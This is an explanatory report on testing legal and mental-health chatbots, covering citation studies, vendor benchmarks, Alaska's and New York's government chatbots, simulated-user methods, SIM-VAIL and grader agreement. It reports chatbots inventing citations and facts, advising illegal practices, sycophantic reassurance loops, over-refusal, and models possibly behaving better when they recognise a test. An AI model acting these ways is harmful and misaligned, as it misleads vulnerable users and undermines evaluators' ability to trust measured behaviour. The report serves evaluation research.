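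Newer models don't reliably invent fewer cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. The share that were fabricated or mismatched fell from about 25% in the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Those models could choose which cases to cite. Naming one particular case from memory is harder, and the best of the 21 models tested in *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) scored below 7 out of 100 on that task.

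If the decision exists, the tester opens page 112 to see whether it supports the claim. The page might be about repairs instead. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether language models can do this check. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and swapped in either a different case or a different page of the same case. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the passage. They caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. With a wrong page, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, often because they accepted any page on the same general topic.

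The models that caught more wrong pages often raised more false alarms. Suppose a document has 100 citations, five of which point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about two of the five and wrongly flag four valid citations, while GPT-4o would catch three and wrongly flag 33. These figures may slightly understate the models' accuracy, because legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, and some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim.

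Giving the checker a search tool helps, but it still misses errors and raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to legal databases. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors overall but 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Judging by the team's scores, only about four in ten of its flags were right, although a few of the flags counted as false were real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. About a quarter of the citations in this test were wrong, and a larger share of the flags would be false in a filing with fewer errors. For now, a program can do most of the first check, but a person still has to check again wherever the answer matters.

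The third check is whether the rule is in force where the tenant lives. Suppose the legislature cut the response period from ten days to five last year. The 2015 decision is real, and the ten-day period may well appear on page 112, but a tenant who relies on it could respond too late. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that common test scores miss this error because they measure whether an answer is faithful to the text the system found, not whether that text is still the law. Each test question therefore needs a place and a date, and someone has to update the reference answer when the law changes. Otherwise, the test will eventually penalise models for correct answers.

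Finally, the tester checks what the reply left out. A good reply would ask when the papers came and whether they are from a court, explain that the deadline depends on the answers, and suggest somewhere to get legal help before then. The chatbot's reply did none of this. It also assumed that a court case had started, which the tenant never mentioned. If the papers are only a letter, there may be nothing to respond to yet, and the tenant might waste a week looking for a court form.

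In a weighted scoring guide, points for a real citation and clear wording can make up for a wrong deadline. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of how models interpret leases, avoids this by defining hard failures, such as giving materially incorrect legal information or answering when it was unsafe to answer. A reply with any hard failure can't pass, however good the rest is. In the test, serious failures fell sharply while ordinary accuracy changed only modestly, so a developer who watched accuracy alone would have missed most of the improvement. For the tenant, a wrong deadline should clearly count as a hard failure, but an imprecise page number probably shouldn't.

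### Measuring the commercial tools

Lawyers can buy products that search a legal database and then have a language model write an answer from the documents found. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, and vendors have advertised it as a cure for hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), from Stanford and Yale, tested such promises with 202 questions they wrote or collected. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or the date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so that they couldn't keep only the ones that made the products look bad. They graded every answer by hand and counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false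 statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or didn't cite a source for its key claims.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

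Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 answering without a search, so searching first helped. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it seldom gave a complete answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to get something wrong.

A simple check that the cited case exists would have missed many of the errors. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it as support. Westlaw's tool described Nebraska's supreme court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. LexisNexis's promise was still true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents.

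Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and didn't present their figures as error rates for everyday use. The results are also out of date, because the vendors have changed their products since. Yet *GPBam* (2026), a German public law test published in November, still cites the range of 17% to 33% when it describes commercial research tools. This may be partly because outsiders have trouble getting access to these products. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the Stanford team had published its first results.

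The largest later comparisons come from Vals AI, a company that tests AI products for particular industries. Its first legal report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks such as summarising documents, but not legal research. LexisNexis withdrew its product from the part that Vals published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). A separate report on legal research, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, followed in October. Six large law firms helped supply its 200 questions and model answers. Vals put the questions to ChatGPT, three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the replies without knowing their source.

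The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average of the three legal products, which did better mainly on the quality of their sources. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and that vLex withdrew its product before publication. Vals lets any vendor withdraw before the results are published, and at least one participant is a Vals customer. The published scores probably overstate how well the industry's products perform, because a vendor that expects to do badly has a strong reason to withdraw.

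These scores, like HealthBench's, include partial credit. Accuracy counted for 50%, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. A clearly written reply that cited the right statute but misread it could therefore score 0 + 40 + 10 = 50%. The lawyers lost points for brevity but got fewer zeros than the AI products. A zero meant that the reply was substantively wrong, unusable or missing. Someone facing eviction would probably care more about avoiding such a reply than about the average score.

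Vals also removed one of the main difficulties lay users face by telling every participant which jurisdiction's law to search, such as California's. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, and only ChatGPT did as well on these as on the others. The tenant's question, which names no state, is harder than nearly every question in this test.

Legal AI has no single current error rate. The best recent measurement of invented citations is 6.57%, for GPT-5.1, and the best independent figures for research tools cover products from 2024 and mid-2025. Rates have probably fallen since, given that OpenAI measured far fewer factual errors in its newer model on prompts that included difficult legal questions. Thomson Reuters has also begun to publish results. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes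 experienced attorneys reviewing the company's CoCounsel product on 50 complex tasks. But Alexander is the Thomson Reuters vice president in charge of CoCounsel's reliability, so a buyer should want somebody else to grade the same tasks.

### Testing the search and the answer separately

A product that searches first can fail in two places. It can find the wrong documents, or it can find the right ones and misread them. To tell these failures apart, a tester needs a lawyer to mark, for each question, the passages that answer it. The tester then records whether the search found those passages and whether the final answer was right. Here are invented results for 100 housing questions:

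| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search found the passages | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Search missed them | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Next, the tester skips the search and gives the model the correct passages for all 100 questions. If it again answers 90% correctly, as it did when the search worked, a perfect search would raise the score from 77 to 90, and the remaining ten errors come from the writing step. The five right answers in the second row probably came from what the model learned about the law in training. If it cited the irrelevant documents for any of them, the Stanford team would have counted that answer as hallucinated.

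A third useful test supplies only passages that don't answer the question. The correct response is then "I don't know." For the tenant's question, a tester could supply a neighbouring state's eviction statute and check whether the response identifies it as the wrong state's law.

The balance between search failures and reasoning errors varies widely between products. Magesh and colleagues compared the documents each tool had found with the answer it wrote. Poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and reasoning errors to 28%. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were 20% and 61%. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), which tried many combinations of search systems and models, concluded that search quality matters most and that search failures cause most hallucinations. That doesn't fit Westlaw's tool in 2024, and *GPBam* notes from earlier work that better access to the relevant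 law doesn't necessarily produce better answers. A developer can't tell whether search or reasoning is at fault without testing its own product.

Many decisions may be relevant to one question, and a few of them may be enough for a sound answer, as *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) found with Canadian cases. This creates a scoring problem particular to law, because a search that returns only three of thirty relevant decisions would score poorly even if those three were enough. Any of several decisions could show the tenant that a landlord needs a court order, but only the current statute gives the deadline. The lawyer who marks the passages should therefore separate those the answer needs from those that could replace one another.

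### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's court system spent more than a year building the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot for probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The project was meant to take three months. The National Center for State Courts provided an initial grant, and LawDroid, a legal technology company, built the system, as NBC News reported in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026). AVA draws only on the court's probate pages and links to them under each answer.

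The team wrote 91 test questions. Staff asked AVA each one, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then adjusted the system. AVA's tone was a problem in trials with users, because grieving people were tired of condolences and didn't want more from a chatbot. AVA also invented facts during testing. When asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, although Alaska has no law school. This was a failure of the writing step, because AVA was supposed to use only its approved material.

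Running and grading 91 questions by hand took too long, so the team cut the list to 16. According to Jeannie Sato, the court system's director of access to justice services, the 16 included questions AVA had got wrong before, complicated questions, and basic ones that users were likely to ask often. This is a sensible way to check that old errors haven't returned, but it is weak evidence of overall accuracy. Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, had told NBC News that AVA needed to be 100% accurate. If the questions were a random sample of what users ask, a chatbot that gets one in ten wrong would still pass all 16 almost one time in five (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). It would pass all 91 about once in 15,000 attempts.

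The short version of *AVA Test Questions* (Court Leader's Advantage, 2026) has 16 questions and covers less than the long version, which has 89 entries as published, including some duplicates. Only the long version includes questions about filing from another state, whether AVA can represent the user, and how to get a protective order against a violent husband. Two questions in the short version, about which bills and which creditors to pay first, are nearly identical, and none is directly about a deadline. Neither version includes the question that led AVA to mention a law school that doesn't exist.

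AVA went live in January 2026, as Court Leader's Advantage confirmed in its *February 17th, 2026* podcast episode. By then the court had lowered its aim. Marz had wanted AVA to do what the court's self-help center staff do, but no longer trusted a chatbot to do that because some of its answers were inaccurate or incomplete. LawDroid expects to repeat the checks as model companies retire old models and release new ones. The court stores the questions and answers, and Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* mentions that outside organisations might audit them and publish a report. The transcripts could also supply new test questions in users' own words.

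### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners find the rules that applied to them. In 2024, reporters from two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it and found that it advised people to break the law. It told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which the city had banned in 2020, and failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

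A simple test could have found all of these errors. In an afternoon, a city lawyer could have written 50 questions from the city's best-known business rules, surely including one on the minimum wage. Instead, reporters did this testing several months after deployment. By contrast, Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots run by Britain's government, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions while the team measured accuracy and safety.

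New York kept its chatbot online after the reports. The city labelled it a beta product more prominently and told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice, THE CITY (2024) reported. The instruction to double-check was odd, because the service was meant to tell people what the law required of them, and a shop owner who could check its answers against the city code would have had little need for it. The city also improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, but readers who continued to test it still found failures.

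The city finally ended the service because of a budget gap. A member of the new mayor's transition team had read the newsrooms' reports and proposed cutting the chatbot as a possible saving. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. By February 4, nearly two years after the first reports of unlawful advice, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended.

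## Testing long conversations with simulated users

New York's business chatbot gave bad advice in single replies, so a list of questions could have exposed it. Conversations about distress can go wrong more gradually. The person who lost their job might mention in the fourth message that they haven't told their family, and in the ninth that they feel like a burden. Several kind replies can add up to encouragement even if each looks fine alone. Testers therefore need whole conversations, but collecting them from human volunteers is slow and expensive. Many now use a simulated user, a language model told to play a person with a given problem and way of talking.

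### One model, three scores

In December 2025, Anthropic reported results from three tests of how Claude models handle suicide and self-harm. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single risky messages. The second used whole conversations, and asking clarifying questions also counted toward the score. In the third, newer models continued real conversations, from partway through, that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

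| Model | Single messages, clear risk | Whole conversations | Continued real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are only 1.4 points apart on the single-message test, but 30 points apart on whole conversations and 55 points apart on the continued ones. Anyone who saw only the single-message scores would have concluded that Opus 4.1 was nearly as good as Opus 4.5.

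Some of the drop from the first column to the second occurs because a longer exchange gives a model more chances to reply inappropriately. If every reply had an independent 98.6% chance of being appropriate, all eleven replies in a conversation would be appropriate about 86% of the time (0.986¹¹ ≈ 0.86), which is also Opus 4.5's score. But the same calculation predicts 73% for Opus 4.1, which scored only 56%. Either the older model got worse as conversations went on, or the conversations contained difficulties that the single messages didn't. The two tests also have different criteria, since a harmless reply can still omit a question that a good conversation needs.

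The continued conversations test whether a model can recover. Anthropic inserts the earlier exchange so that the model reads the old replies as its own, a technique called prefilling. Models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said, and Anthropic considers this the harder test. Opus 4.5 nevertheless scored higher on it, at 91%, than on whole conversations. The two tests use different material, so this result doesn't show that recovering is easier than avoiding problems from the start. The real conversations also come only from people who sent them to Anthropic through the feedback button, and these people may differ from those who left without sending feedback.

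### How a simulated conversation works

The tester starts by writing a persona, which usually specifies a condition, an intent and how openly the person discloses any risk. For the lost-job case, the persona might be a warehouse manager with depression who lost their job this morning, wants to hear that there is no point in looking for another, and admits to suicidal thoughts only if the chatbot asks. A second persona could be identical except that the manager mentions those thoughts in the first message. If a chatbot does well with the second persona and badly with the first, it probably responds when users disclose suicidal thoughts but doesn't ask about them.

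Next, the tester sets the maximum number of turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. The limit has to be the same for every chatbot being compared, since longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail. A language model then plays the persona while the chatbot under test answers.

Each persona needs several runs because both sides of the conversation vary from one run to the next. Suppose a chatbot fails in 20% of its conversations with the warehouse manager. A tester who does three runs would see no failures about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With ten runs, that would happen only about one time in ten.

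Finally, an automated grader scores each exchange and the whole conversation. The tester needs both. The scores for each exchange show where the conversation went wrong, which an average can hide. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful), nine replies that score 1 and one that scores 10 average only 1.9. A score for the whole conversation can pick up repetition that no single exchange reveals.

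Simulated users also reduce the risk that a model has already trained on the test questions, because they write new messages every time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an April 2026 article on chatbot safety, describes this risk as a weakness of fixed prompt sets. However, two chatbots never face quite the same test with simulated users. If one asks the warehouse manager a good question in its second reply, it gets information that the other never sees, and the rest of its conversation takes a different course.

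### The same model with and without its instructions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report from September, follows this procedure. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy experts write each simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the messages. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic tests each model through the API without a system prompt and, where the public can use it there, on Claude.ai with the standing instructions in place. These are the results for suicide and self-harm, with Anthropic's margins of error for the conversations:

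| Model | Single messages, API | Whole conversations, API | Whole conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.7% | 54% (± 14) | not available |

The API scores for whole conversations are too imprecise to rank the models. The margin of error is 14 points, which is what about 50 independent conversations would give, and most of the differences between models are smaller than that. Mythos 5 has the best score on single messages and the worst on conversations, which is another reason not to use single-message scores as a substitute for conversation scores.

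Fable 5.1 passes 60% of conversations through the API without the system prompt and 94% on Claude.ai with it, a difference too large to be chance. The system prompt slightly increases over-refusal, with refusals of harmless single messages on the subject rising from none to 0.45%. Other companies' apps built on the same model may not have this protection, and Anthropic encourages their developers to add comparable safeguards.

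Fable 5.1's 60% is not directly comparable with the 86% that Opus 4.5 scored in December, because Anthropic revises its tests between releases, which changes the results even for the same model. Opus 4.5 is not in the September table, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop comes from a harder test and how much from a weaker model. Some of the decline may be real. In its June report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged regressions in how they handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. Anthropic announced newer models on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

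Developers can't tell from a pass rate what to fix, so Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts. They found that the new model asked directly about suicidal thoughts more often than Mythos 5 did, and more often distinguished them from urges to self-harm without suicidal intent. It also avoided promising that a call to a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services, which a chatbot can't guarantee. But it sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, which could validate self-harm as a way of coping, and it sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help and slightly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. These remarks appeared in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support, so a grader looking for an overall good answer could easily have let them pass. Anthropic counted them as faults and rewrote part of the system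 prompt before launch, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

For eating disorders, Anthropic reports percentages only for single messages and relies on its experts' assessments for longer conversations. When a user described restricting food, the model still tended to calculate figures such as calorie estimates, mostly to persuade the person to eat more. The intention is sensible, but Anthropic worries that such numbers can become harmful benchmarks. The Claude.ai system prompt reduced this behavior too.

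### SIM-VAIL

The most detailed public study of this kind is SIM-VAIL, by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026). It appeared in February as a preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, and in August in Nature Medicine as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. The researchers work mainly at University College London and Oxford. A fund of the UK's AI Security Institute paid for the study. One of the two corresponding authors also works for Microsoft AI, which competes with the companies whose models the study tested.

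The team created 30 personas by combining five vulnerabilities with six intents. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment (a persistent fear of being abandoned). The intents were to have a belief confirmed, to get permission for something risky, to get reassurance or an excuse to avoid something, to become close to the chatbot, to play down symptoms, and to present symptoms as admirable. Each persona had three conversations with each of nine models, for a total of 810. Conversations typically lasted eight turns, and at most ten.

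Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users. It was instructed to speak naturally, to steer toward the intent without stating it, and never to ask for methods or plans for self-harm, violence or crime, so any harmful reply came without an openly forbidden request. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. Three psychiatrists had selected 13 of its measures as relevant to mental health, including overall concerning behavior, therapeutic quality, and specific faults such as reinforcing a false belief or inviting dependence.

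Overall risk was highest with psychosis and mania and lowest with OCD. Replies were worst when users wanted closeness or admiration for an extreme state, and least bad when they wanted reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk scores and xAI's Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except among the Grok models.

In the published statistics, the choice of chatbot accounted for roughly twice as much of the variation in overall risk as the user's vulnerability did, and roughly six times as much as the user's intent. The preprint reported far smaller effects for all three and ranked intent above vulnerability, but the later, published figures are the ones to use. One of the more complex results is identical in both versions, so the team probably changed the calculation and kept the same conversations.

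A chatbot's average score doesn't describe it well, because its performance varies with the kind of user. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were close to the other models on one measure of risk when the user had OCD, but became much riskier when the user was manic. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with users who wanted closeness or admiration. A hospital choosing a chatbot for patients with bipolar disorder would want the scores for mania, because the overall ranking could mislead it.

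SIM-VAIL's ranking may favour Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out safest. Another copy of the model wrote the user's side of the conversations, and it may handle messages in its own style better than other models do. The team had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 grade the conversations again, and the two sets of scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.9. That makes a biased grader less likely but doesn't address the choice of simulated user. The team also reached every model through an API. In Anthropic's tests, adding the consumer system prompt raised one model's score by 34 points, so SIM-VAIL's results may be a poor guide to the apps people use. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and people now mostly use newer ones.

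### How reassurance becomes a loop

The name SIM-VAIL refers to what Weilnhammer and colleagues call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which the chatbot repeatedly does something that would help most people but reinforces the process keeping this person unwell. For example, enthusiasm about someone's plans is usually welcome, but if the person is manic and has stopped sleeping, it may lead to bigger plans and keep them awake even longer.

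OCD is the clearest example. Suppose a parent has touched a door handle and is afraid of giving their child a dangerous infection. The chatbot correctly explains that the risk is tiny. The parent feels better for a few minutes, then wonders about a small cut on one finger and asks again. The chatbot reassures them again, in more detail. Because asking brings relief, the parent returns sooner with the next doubt, and by the fifth round, asking the chatbot has become part of their compulsive ritual, along with hand-washing.

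Each of those replies could be accurate and kind, and a scoring guide for single messages would probably give the fifth the same score as the first. A better fifth reply would point out that the question keeps coming back and that another guarantee is unlikely to help for long. It might also mention exposure and response prevention, a treatment in which people face what they fear without performing the ritual. That would be a strange reply to the first question, since most people who ask once about a door handle just want to know.

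This may also explain part of SIM-VAIL's finding that risk was lowest with OCD. That finding is based on the overall score for concerning behavior, which measures whether the chatbot did something dangerous, and telling someone that a door handle is safe isn't dangerous. The study scored reassurance loops separately, and conversations about OCD leaned toward that kind of harm even though their overall risk was low. The grader also scored each exchange of one message and one reply independently, which makes repetition easy to miss, so it has to be detected through the scores for whole conversations.

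### Risk over several turns

On average, concerning behavior increased as the conversations continued, and fastest with mania and psychosis. The team sorted the conversations into four patterns: risk stayed low, rose gradually, rose just after the first exchange and remained high, or rose and then fell because the chatbot recovered. A test that stopped after one reply would miss most of the conversations in the second and third groups.

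Some of the rise may come from the method. The simulated user could end a conversation once it judged that the test had achieved its purpose, so the last exchange of a short conversation may often be one of its worst. The software could also rewind a conversation and try a different message. Many apps let users do this too, but few users do it as persistently as a program.

An experiment in the published version provides stronger evidence. The researchers replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation with a safer one, and the exchanges that followed became safer too, according to the University of Oxford. This suggests that the chatbot's early reply helped cause the later trouble, and that the simulated user wasn't solely responsible. The result gives developers a reason to focus on the first reply that agrees too readily. The team also wrote instructions for the reverse experiment,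 which replaces the user's message with a calmer one from the same person.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also argue that reducing one risk can increase another. They used a statistical method to find the combinations of scores on which conversations differ most. The main combination accounts for 62% of the variation and runs from good therapeutic quality to sycophancy, reinforced beliefs and support for risky actions, so most of the risks rise and fall together. The trade-off appears in the next combination, which runs from dependence and reassurance to stigma and harm to others and accounts for only 8.5%. This trade-off is plausible, since a chatbot that is careful not to encourage attachment can come across as cold. But the analysis compares existing conversations, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a chatbot to avoid one of these faults.

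In December 2025, Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been too agreeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. It believes this reduction largely explains Opus's lower score. Both rates may overstate the problem, because Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies and some may have needed little correction.

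### Where simulated users go wrong

A simulated user can be too cooperative. Developers train language models to be agreeable, and a model playing the warehouse manager may accept the first suggestion to call a helpline, thank the chatbot and say goodbye. The chatbot then passes the test without doing anything difficult. A real person might answer that they called once and it made things worse. Anthropic's reviewers found that its model sometimes agreed with this kind of fear. That fault appears only if the simulated user resists, so testers can write such reluctance into the persona.

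A fault of SIM-VAIL's simulated users is that they pursue their aim throughout a conversation. The University of Oxford warns that the study deliberately puts chatbots under stress and doesn't estimate how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use. Persistent personas are probably the right choice for finding weaknesses, but comparing two versions of a product for its typical users requires simulated users who change the subject, misread a reply or leave halfway through.

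Simulated users can also be too explicit. A model told to play someone with depression may list symptoms in complete sentences, which makes the risk easy to spot. To check for this, the SIM-VAIL team asked 27 clinicians to rate 488 exchanges, partly on whether a real person might have typed the message. The instructions told them to look for abbreviations, run-on sentences and hedging. The clinicians saw only one exchange at a time, so they couldn't judge whether a simulated user stayed believable over ten turns.

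Ten turns is also short, because the weakening that OpenAI acknowledges in long conversations may appear only later, and a person who returns every evening for a month may exchange hundreds of messages. Anthropic's tests for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions run for dozens of exchanges, which is closer to such use. But longer tests cost more, and the simulated user may start to repeat itself or contradict its own story.

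Simulated users can also be stereotyped. Each SIM-VAIL persona has one condition and one aim, while many real patients have several of each. None of the 30 has an eating disorder or an addiction as its main problem. Clinicians can add cases, and some research teams give the simulated user an internal state, such as mood or trust, that changes in response to what the chatbot writes. The published SIM-VAIL study also includes six healthy users with everyday problems, such as a difficult email or a week of poor sleep. They help show whether a chatbot's faults depend on the user's illness. They could also help catch over-refusal, such as when a chatbot responds to a week of poor sleep by referring the user to a crisis line.

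A chatbot may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. SIM-VAIL's grader scores signs of this, along with how realistic the scenario is and whether the simulated user malfunctioned. Testers can use these scores to set aside conversations that aren't worth grading. A low recognition score is only weak evidence that the chatbot didn't notice the test, because it can treat a conversation as a test without mentioning it.

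Using real conversations is the best way to fix several of these problems. Transluce made its simulated users more realistic with anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude. Most researchers can't get such information. Anthropic's method of continuing real conversations goes further, since the person's words are authentic up to the point where the new model takes over. But the person can't reply to the new model. A tester could have a simulated user continue in the person's place, with consent and with identifying details removed, but would then have to check that the simulated user writes the way the person did.

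## Checking the people and programs that grade the answers

Every test described so far requires a judgment on each reply, usually from an automated grader. Running 20 models on the 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, for instance, produces 12,200 replies, far more than a few clinicians could read before every release. If the grader is wrong about which replies are safe, the scores will be wrong, however good the questions are.

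To check an automated grader, a team has several clinicians grade the same replies independently, without knowing which model wrote them. The team measures how often the clinicians agree, because a program can't reliably match a standard that the experts don't share. It then settles disagreements by majority vote or discussion to get a consensus verdict on each reply. The automated grader grades the same replies using the same scoring guide, and the team compares its verdicts with the consensus.

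### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two clinicians each label 100 replies as safe or unsafe:

| | Clinician B: safe | Clinician B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Clinician A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies, so their raw agreement is 90%. But each of them calls 90% of the replies safe, and two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would also agree most of the time. Both would say "safe" on 81% of the replies (0.9 × 0.9) and "unsafe" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for a chance agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 18% the clinicians achieved:

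kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. One common scale calls 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. The low value here reflects a real problem, because the clinicians agreed on only five of the 15 replies that at least one of them called unsafe. Kappa also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe ratings. If each clinician had called half of the replies unsafe and they had still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

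This makes the 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians hard to interpret, because it is raw agreement on whether a reply was desirable. Agreement of 77% corresponds to a kappa of 0.54 if the clinicians called half of the replies undesirable, but only 0.28 if they called a fifth undesirable. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair but doesn't give the share of undesirable replies.

### VERA-MH's simulated users and question flow

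The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians checked the test's grader. The grader was more lenient than the clinicians. It matched their ratings 60% of the time on how supportive the chatbot was, but only 41% of the time on how well the chatbot asked about suicide risk. The clinicians also rated inconsistently with one another, so the team had to improve the scoring guide as well as the grader.

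*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the redesigned test. The early simulated users wrote polished messages several paragraphs long and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team now tells them to leave when they no longer expect anything useful, and many end the conversation in apparent frustration. The number of personas has grown from 10 to 100, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk. The team recommends two conversations of up to 30 turns with each persona.

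The grader rates five aspects of each conversation: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of what an AI should do. The ratings are "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". In the first version, the grader read the whole guide and picked a rating, and nobody could tell why. It now answers up to 35 questions, one at a time. Most are yes-or-no questions about a specific fault, and the most serious faults come first. A "yes" determines the rating for that aspect, and the grader moves on to the next aspect. A chatbot earns "best practice" only if the grader finds none of the faults.

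If the person who lost their job says they feel like a burden, and the chatbot responds kindly but never asks about suicidal thoughts, that omission alone gets it a rating of "high potential for harm" on asking about risk. In a weighted guide like HealthBench's, kindness could have partly offset the omission. The developer also learns which fault caused the rating, but not whether there were lesser faults in the same aspect. Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that a full run on one model costs about $220. VERA-MH reaches models through an API, so it can't assess a crisis banner or a human review team.

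### How well the VERA-MH grader matched clinicians

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026, JMIR AI) checked the question flow on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Spring Health paid for the study and employed the six clinicians who did the grading. All the authors work for the company and hold shares in it.

One psychologist and two counselors or therapists graded five aspects of each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part. Of the 450 final ratings, 336 were unanimous and 113 were decided by majority. All three clinicians disagreed on the remaining one, so the psychologist's rating counted.

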